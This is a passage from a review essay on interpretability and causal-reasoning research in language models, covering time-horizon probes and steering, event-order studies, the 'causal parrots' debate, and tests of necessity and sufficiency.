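The classifiers are nearly perfect for every model, including Pythia-12B, which itself labelled the sentences only a little better than chance. Shuffled labels and random directions both gave about 50%. Shuffled labels give about 50% on new sentences anyway, so this is weaker evidence that the classifiers had found real information about time than Gupta and Shenk suggest. In the first set, nearly all the horizons come from a list of 13 phrases, so the classifier may simply recognise the phrases. The best layer for these sentences was layer 1 of 26 in Gemma2-2B and layer 3 of 40 in Qwen3-14B.

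The implied horizons are more interesting because the sentences contain no words for time. In all seven models, the best layer for implied horizons came later, about halfway through Qwen3-14B, which fits the idea that the network must first infer how long the activity takes. A word-count baseline would show how much of the 99% comes from typical vocabulary, such as "estate plan".

Gupta and Shenk also wrote sentences with ten horizons, from a child due "tomorrow" to one due "in five hundred years". The average state moved along the classifier's direction roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of days. They conclude that the models represent how long a period is, not merely which of two periods is longer. The evidence for that is thin, partly because the logarithms of the ten horizons rise in fairly even steps, which makes a logarithmic scale hard to tell from simple ranking.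 The logarithmic fit was also better by only 2.6 to 4.8 points on AIC, a criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters, and Gupta and Shenk call any difference below 6 inconclusive.

### Steering a time horizon

The same study contains some of the best evidence that the information a classifier can read from a model differs from the information the model uses. Gupta and Shenk ranked each model's attention heads by how well a classifier could read the horizon from them, and again by how much patching them changed the output. In most cases the two top-ten lists had no heads in common, and they never shared more than about three.

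Gupta and Shenk next copied only one component of the state from a long-horizon sentence into a short-horizon one. This component lies along the line from the average short-horizon state to the average long-horizon state. In Gemma2-2B and Pythia-12B, copying it reproduced much of the effect of copying the whole state in the early layers, but less in layers nearer the output. In Llama-3.1-8B it had almost no effect, although the classifiers worked as well on that model as on any other. They can't tell whether Llama-3.1-8B stores the horizon along a different line or the run had a technical fault.

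Gupta and Shenk's steering results look much stronger. As they increased the steering strength from 0 to 1, the median probability of a long horizon rose from 0.02 to 1.00 for stated horizons and from 0.06 to 0.97 for implied ones. But that probability comes from a classifier on the last layer, so the result shows that the effect of steering lasts through the layers in between, not that the model would write a different plan. They acknowledge that they did not test behaviour in that way.

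Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that adding a direction to the activations at layer 22 of Qwen3-4B multiplied the model's odds of preferring a long-term completion to a short-term one by about 3.4. Slightly stronger steering degraded the text. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, four to seven layers before the classifier was most accurate.

### Readable long before it has an effect

In *Lagged Coupling* (September 2026), Xun followed this gap through training in six Pythia models, ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using copies saved at eight stages. At each stage, Xun trained a classifier to read the target of a simple task from the model's internal states, measured how well the model's own output separated right from wrong answers, and then pushed the states along the classifier's direction.

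The scores for the classifiers and the models' output are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. From step 1,000 of 143,000 onward, the classifiers scored at least 0.99 for every model size. The output of the 12-billion-parameter model rose from 0.52 at the start of training to 0.91 at the end. Steering had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training stage. It made the answers worse in four, all within the first 2,000 steps, and better in one. With 48 tests at this threshold, chance alone would produce about one apparent improvement.

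Xun concludes that information becomes readable well before it has any influence on the output, and that this gap persists in larger models. A classifier that monitors a model well can therefore be useless for controlling it. The pattern also held, more weakly, in two sizes of another open model, OLMo-2.

The design limits the conclusion. A network that has finished less than 1% of its training can't have learned much, so a score of 0.99 at that stage suggests that the target was visible in the prompt's wording. The tasks also contrast answer formats and have nothing to do with events. For the two largest models, the measurement noise was about twice the largest steering effect found anywhere, so small real effects could have gone unnoticed.

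The choice of direction may explain part of the gap. Training fits a classifier's weights to whatever best predicts the label, including features that later layers don't use. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes classifiers restricted to directions that strongly affect later layers. Their median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering with them worked much better.

### Event order and event causes in recent models

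There is little evidence of this kind about events. No one seems to have published a study that trains classifiers on the internal states of a text model from 2025 or 2026 to tell which of two events in a passage came first, or which caused the other.

A probe for event order in a model's internal states would have to separate the order of events from their position in the text. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) shows that a linear formula can recover the order in which segments of a long text appeared. The states carried more of this information after the model's built-in encoding of position was removed. In a story told from beginning to end, a classifier could therefore score well on event order by detecting narration order, so the test passages would need many flashbacks.

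The closest study of events is *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which had four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories and had GPT-6 Sol mark 23,355 events in them. Each event changed something within a character, between characters or in the story's world, or more than one of these. A classifier then predicted, from the hidden state at the end of each event, which kinds of change the next events would bring.

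For the next event, the classifiers had an average precision of 0.64 to 0.75, compared with 0.43 to 0.47 for a baseline that used only how common each kind of event was. They stayed above that baseline for at least four events ahead. Jung and colleagues also trained predictors on the text so far, and the hidden states did better than the text only for the very next event, which narrows the claim considerably.

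Steering worked in one of the two models tested. Pushing OLMo-3.1-32B along the direction for social events raised or lowered the share of such events in its stories, but somewhat reduced their quality. Gemma-4-31B did not respond in the same way, although the classifiers had predicted its next events most accurately. A model could also predict what kind of event comes next without knowing what caused it. For example, it could anticipate a quarrel because stories of a certain type usually have one.

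The most direct test of order uses sound. *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes pairs of ten-second recordings that contain the same two sounds in opposite orders, with a question about whether one sound occurs before or after the other. The researchers replaced parts of the model's internal state for one recording with the matching parts from the other. In the early layers, swapping the audio states strongly affected the answer, while swapping the text states had little effect. By the middle layers, the timing information had moved to the words that name the sounds.

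The same design would work on stories. Two versions of Omar's afternoon could use the same sentences about the nap and the post but differ in an earlier phrase that determines which came first. A researcher could then swap the model's internal states between the versions to find where it represents the order and whether its answer depends on that representation.

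## Arguments over whether scores show causal understanding

Researchers who dispute whether language models understand causes often accept the same test scores but disagree about how the models got them. In 2023, GPT-4 picked the right causal direction for 96% of a well-known set of cause-and-effect pairs. For one pair, altitude and temperature, it may have reasoned about mountains and air, or it may have relied on text saying that it gets colder as you climb.

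### The case from GPT-4's scores

Emre Kıcıman, Robert Ness, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan made the best-known case for the models in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023). Part of their evidence came from the Tübingen pairs, 108 pairs of quantities in which one causes the other. Researchers use them to test statistical methods that try to infer the direction of causation from measurements, but the language models received only the names of the quantities. *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023), a survey, lists the models' accuracies on the pairs.

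| | Worked from | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PNL-MLP, a statistical method | measurements | 75.0 |
| Mosaic, the best statistical method | measurements | 83.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | names | 81.0 |
| GPT-4 | names | 96.0 |

GPT-4 and the statistical methods performed different tasks, since GPT-4 saw no data and the statistical methods had no information about what altitude is. The result shows that GPT-4 has much knowledge about the world that the statistical methods lack, but not that it could discover a cause nobody had described. GPT-4 scored 78.4% on a dataset about nerve pain, where the facts are more specialised.

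The test also has no "neither" option, so the tendency to over-attribute causes that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-4 does not lower the model's score.

Kıcıman and colleagues also tested the GPT models on CRASS, a 2022 set of counterfactual questions, and the models beat all earlier methods. In an item of this type, Omar puts a loaf in a hot oven, and the model must say what would have happened if he had not, which takes only everyday knowledge of ovens. Zhao, Yan and Hu point out that CRASS items typically have a single premise, while real cases involve long accounts, several interacting events and unobserved factors. In *CausalEval*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, got 76.7% on CRASS but only 56.8% on CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions that require formal causal calculation.

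Their third kind of evidence is harder to explain as recall. GPT-4 beat earlier methods at judging which event in a short story was necessary for an outcome and which was sufficient. In the case of the two assassins, the first shot was sufficient for the death but not necessary, because the second man would have fired. That judgment depends on what the second man was about to do, so a model can't recall it as a general fact about shots and deaths.

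Kıcıman and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised the Tübingen pairs by giving them the first few columns of the dataset and asking for the rest. GPT-4 reproduced 61% of the missing cells and 25% of whole rows, and GPT-3.5 reproduced 58% and 19%. The survey concludes that the dataset was probably in the training data, but memorisation falls well short of explaining the models' accuracy.

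That check measures whether a model memorized the dataset, not whether it memorized the facts. A model that could not reproduce any row might still have read many times that temperature falls with altitude. Zhijing Jin and colleagues came closer to testing for memorized facts with CLadder, which includes versions with nonsense variables. GPT-4 scored 5.34 points lower on those than on the versions that agree with common sense. The survey treats this as a small effect. Whether it is small depends on how far above 50% GPT-4 scored on the common-sense versions, and Gemma's score suggests that the questions are hard.

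### The causal parrots argument

In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Zečević, Willig and colleagues attribute the high scores to recall. They were responding partly to Judea Pearl, who had called large models "castles in the air", and they started from the causal hierarchy theorem, which belongs to Pearl's framework. Under this theorem, observations of a system can't settle causal questions about it without added causal assumptions.

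Their example is the finding that countries which eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head. The obvious explanation is that rich countries have more of both. Suppose half of all countries are rich. Each rich country has a 50% chance of eating a lot of chocolate and, independently, a 50% chance of having many laureates. Poor countries have no chance of either.

- Among the heavy chocolate eaters, half have many laureates. Among the other countries, one in six do.
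- If someone made every country eat a lot of chocolate, a quarter of them would have many laureates, exactly as before.

Someone with only the counts can't tell whether the chocolate matters. Someone who has read that wealth explains both can answer immediately.

Zečević and colleagues see a loophole in the theorem, because text contains people's conclusions about why things happened as well as records of what happened. They define a "meta" model as one whose observable output contains the answers to questions about interventions in some other system, and they think the process that produces encyclopedias is similar. A language model can then learn which answers go with which causal questions, just as it learns any other association between words. They call this kind of association a correlation of causal facts.

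From this they conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact appeared in its training data and giving it is the answer that best fits that data. Proving this would take three things:

1. identifying the process that put the causal facts into the training text
2. showing that the right answers are also the ones that minimise the model's training error
3. showing that models do give those facts as answers.

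They consider the first two practically impossible and test only the third. But a model that reasons would also give true answers, so this test can't distinguish between the two explanations. The conjecture's sharper predictions are that models should fail on relations nobody has written down and repeat falsehoods that many people have written down.

In one of the paper's experiments, a program answered causal questions by looking up facts. It stored 16,567 cause-and-effect pairs from ConceptNet as sentences, each with a numerical representation computed by an OpenAI model, and answered each new question by finding the closest sentence. This worked for all five wordings of the question whether smoking causes cancer, because ConceptNet contains that fact. The answers were unreliable when no matching fact was found. Any program that looks up facts would produce this pattern, so the result doesn't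 show that GPT-3 answers questions the same way.

Their small test with invented words is more informative, and it counts against their argument. They gave models links such as "Quab causes Blaong" and asked what followed, mixing these with real-world chains and unconnected ones.

| Right answers | Invented words (6) | All items (15) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6 | 13 |
| GPT-4, with worked examples | 6 | 15 |
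| Luminous | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-3 | 0 | 5 |
| OPT | 0 | 4 |

No training text states what a Quab causes. Zečević and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had seen an earlier version of their experiments, but they call this speculation and apply it to the questions about physics and lettered chains, not to those with invented words. A defender of the conjecture could reply that GPT-4 had learned from text the general rule that causes form chains. But if the conjecture allows a model to learn a general rule and apply it to things it has never read about, it rules out little. Six questions is also a very small sample.

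Zečević and colleagues conclude that language models "cannot be causal". The theorem doesn't support that because, as they note themselves, text supplies the causal assumptions the theorem requires. They also base the claim on models learning from text and never from physical measurements. But most people who know that smoking causes cancer haven't seen the measurements either, and Zečević and colleagues remark that people, too, simply recall that it is colder at higher altitudes.

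Their reply to the Tübingen result is mixed. They quote the dataset's makers, who don't guarantee that every answer is correct. If many answers were wrong, though, a score of 96% would be stronger evidence of memorisation, because a model that reasoned well would disagree with the wrong ones. They also cite one pair, the week of measurement and the protein content of cows' milk, as a sign that accuracy on such data is meaningless. It would be fairer to call that pair too easy, since milk can't change what week it is and a model can get the answer right without knowing anything about cows.

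The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. According to Zečević and colleagues, Kıcıman and colleagues acknowledged an early version of the parrot idea as a reasonable explanation of their results. Zečević and colleagues describe their own findings as complementary, and conclude that models are rather poor parrots because they often fail to repeat facts that must have been in their training data.

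### Retrieval, reasoning and writing one word at a time

Chi and colleagues divide causal reasoning into two levels, based on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. Level-1 reasoning retrieves causal knowledge from the model's parameters or from the text in the prompt. Level-2 reasoning uses that knowledge to work out new causal relations. They argue that current models can do only level-1 reasoning.

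CausalProbe-2024 doesn't separate the two levels well. Every question comes with a summary of a news story, and retrieving an answer from the prompt is level 1 by definition. The summaries also improved the scores significantly. In addition, a recent article may contain only causal relations that were already known. For example, a mayor's use of a chatbot to write speeches was news in 2024, but people already knew that chatbots speed up speechwriting. The lower scores on CausalProbe-2024 also have several other possible causes, so they are weak evidence about level 2.

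Chi and colleagues also make a theoretical argument. In next-word prediction, each word depends only on the words before it, but ordinary sentences sometimes mention an effect before its cause. They conclude that this training makes models good at reusing familiar causal statements but poor at grasping causes in text that is unfamiliar or not told in causal order.

The order in which a model produces words doesn't restrict what it can represent about them. Take the alarm and the burnt loaf. The probability of both can be broken down in either direction:

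P(burnt) × P(alarm | burnt) = P(alarm) × P(burnt | alarm)

To continue the sentence "The smoke alarm rang because the loaf had", a model has to give "burned" a high probability and "risen" a low one, which takes information about what sets off smoke alarms. The sentence mentions the effect before the cause, but a system that writes them in this order can have the same beliefs about loaves and alarms as one that writes the cause first. People also speak one word at a time and often mention the effect first.

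Training rewards a model for predicting words, so if word order alone predicts well, the model may learn only word order. Llama 2 did this when Joshi and colleagues trained it on invented events. Chi and colleagues concede that a large training corpus expresses the same fact in many ways, so models may still infer the right relation in some complex cases. The risk that a model learns only word order depends on the data and on later training. GPT-5 Thinking was about as accurate on backward stories as on forward ones, but GPT-4o was not.

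*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) renews the argument against models that read only from left to right. But in its own results, GPT-5 answered an average of 99.88% of questions correctly at reasoning depths from 0 to 11, without solved examples. GPT-4.1, given five examples, answered 92.5% correctly at depth 1 and 70.5% at depth 2. Both models write one token at a time, so that can't explain the difference between them.

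### Checking necessity and sufficiency against the truth

Some researchers have tried to measure reasoning more directly by comparing a model's beliefs about causes with values they can calculate. González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, use two quantities from Pearl's work. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an outcome would not have happened without the cause, in cases where both occurred. For example, PN is the share of people who would have saved their loaf by staying awake, among those who fell asleep and burned it. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome, in cases where neither occurred. In the same example, PS is the share of people who would have burned their loaf by falling asleep, among those who stayed awake and had a good one.

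If the cause x never prevents the outcome y, both can be calculated:

PN = [P(y) − P(y | do(not x))] ÷ P(x and y)

PS = [P(y | do(x)) − P(y)] ÷ P(neither x nor y)

González and Nori use the whole numbers from 1 to 400 and treat divisibility by 3 as the cause and divisibility by 6 as the outcome.

| | Divisible by 6 | Not divisible by 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 3 | 66 | 67 |
| Not divisible by 3 | 0 | 267 |

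If no number were divisible by 3, none would be divisible by 6, so PN is (66 − 0) ÷ 66, which is 1. If every number were divisible by 3, the 200 even ones would be divisible by 6, so PS is (200 − 66) ÷ 267, or about 0.50. Being divisible by 3 is always necessary for being divisible by 6, and it is sufficient about half the time, when the number is even.

The researchers then asked the models ordinary questions (is 10 divisible by 6?) and counterfactual ones (would 10 be divisible by 6 if it were divisible by 3?), and calculated PN and PS from the answers. GPT-4's PN was 0.984 and its PS was 0.505, both very close to the correct values.

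PN is very sensitive to mistakes. If a model wrongly answers that 20 of the 400 numbers would still be divisible by 6 without being divisible by 3, its error rate is 5%, but PN drops to (66 − 20) ÷ 66, or 0.70. With 80 such mistakes, PN falls to −0.21. A probability can't be negative, so the model's answers to the two sets of questions contradict each other.

In a smaller comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the ordinary questions almost perfectly but got more than a quarter of the counterfactual ones wrong. One would expect this pattern from a model that had learned to recognise multiples of 6 without learning the rule behind them. On two harder problems, about sums of three numbers and about sharing out sweets, none of the three GPT models matched the true values of both PN and PS. GPT-2 got PN right for the sums, but its PS was clearly wrong.

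A match with the true values still doesn't prove reasoning, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The questions rely on impossible premises, such as 10 being divisible by 3, and a person might reasonably object to them. The method also requires knowing the true causal structure in advance, which González and Nori acknowledge as a limitation. This is easy in arithmetic, but no one knows the true PN for a politician's anger and a crackdown, and the crowd workers who graded causes for *CRAB* had low agreement with one another.

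*Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (2024) evaluates each question and its counterfactual together. If a model gets 90% of each kind right, it may get both right in anywhere from 80% to 90% of cases, and only the combined score shows the actual rate. The same applies to the paired questions about "before" and "after".

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests whether each step a model writes before its answer is necessary for that answer, and whether the step is sufficient alone. For one film review, GPT-5.4 wrote five steps, all of them sufficient and none necessary. General-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored below 18% on necessity, and the paper calls their reasoning "decorative".

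"Decoration" is too strong a word for the models' reasoning. People can usually tell at once whether a review is favourable, and any reasons they give afterwards are decoration too. The two DeepSeek-R1 models that the paper tested had a necessity of 36–40% on judging reviews and 91–93% on mathematics problems, where later steps depend on earlier ones. Still, the low figures show that a well-written chain of reasons is poor evidence of how a model reached an answer.

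### What understanding should require

A useful standard for causal understanding would be one that attentive people mostly meet and that models can't meet through recall alone. Four requirements recur in this research.

The first requirement is to follow the text when it conflicts with what usually happens, which people don't always do. When Zečević and colleagues asked GPT-3 whether a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers is heavier, it chose the metal, as many people do. It answered correctly when the prompt warned that most people give that answer. People do well on short stories when they take some care, as graduate students did when they reconstructed the chains of events in the stories by Yamin and colleagues.

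A model that understands causes should also be able to apply what it has learned to events that nobody has described. It would be unfair to require that it learned nothing from other people's statements, because people learn most of what they know about causes that way. Invented words test transfer cleanly, but they remove the background knowledge that people use to judge real cases, so success with real but unfamiliar events matters too.

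Consistency is the easiest requirement to check but the weakest evidence of causal understanding. A model that contradicts itself can't have a stable representation of what happened, but one that has memorised a false claim will repeat it however the question is worded. There also seem to be no human consistency scores for the paired questions about time.

The last requirement, correctly predicting what would change if some detail were different, is probably the hardest to meet without causal understanding, provided the changed case isn't itself familiar. On the questions of this kind in *METER*, students scored well above every model.

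People usually meet the standard on short, clear passages, but less reliably when they have to grade a cause or infer an unstated one. A fair test would hold models to the human level on the same items, though most of the datasets have no human score.

Zečević and colleagues compare their argument against causal understanding in language models to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. Anyone convinced by Searle can accept that a model answers every question correctly and still deny that it understands. On that view, no score could count for or against the claim that the model understands. Tests can settle only the disagreement about which new cases a model will get right.

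### The dispute since 2025

Amit Sharma, who co-wrote the 2023 case for the models, has since co-written a criticism of that kind of evidence. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have tested models on causal graphs that the models had memorised, many of which date from the 1990s. Given only the name of the "Cancer" graph, GPT-4 could list all its variables. This is better evidence of memorisation than the 2023 cell-filling test, because a model could not work out which variables someone had chosen by reasoning about cancer.

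A further test used four causal graphs that experts had drawn more recently, and models whose training data ended before then. One method of extracting a graph from a language model had an F1 of 0.93 on an old graph called Asia and 0.54 on a new one about Alzheimer's disease. On a new graph of 63 variables about complications of COVID-19, its F1 was 0.05.

Recall can't be the whole reason for the drop. The five experts behind the Alzheimer's graph disagreed a good deal, and the final version keeps any link that two of them accepted, so parts of it are hard for anyone to guess. GPT-4 Turbo, which came out after the new graphs and could have been trained on them, did about as well as the earlier models. Srivastava and colleagues got better results by combining the models' knowledge with a statistical method, reaching an F1 of 0.67 on the Alzheimer's graph. They consider the models a useful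 source of background knowledge even if the models only recall what they were trained on.

When GPT-4 was new, Zečević and colleagues objected, among other things, that models could not work from actual measurements. That objection no longer holds up well. *CausalDS* (2026) tests models as agents that analyse data to answer causal questions. GPT-6 passed 96.1% of the tasks in one of its rankings and 90.4% in another, compared with 81.0% and 69.0% for GPT-5.5. An agent can do well by choosing the right standard method and running it, so these scores may not reflect any grasp of the events behind the numbers. They do show that the newest models can do more than repeat causal claims from their training text.

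Most critics of the newer models no longer argue that these models can't reason causally. *CausalityCheck* argues instead that a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. Zhao, Yan and Hu accept that advanced models do very well on simple counterfactuals, but ask for tests drawn from medical records and legal cases, with long causal chains and several causes of different strengths.
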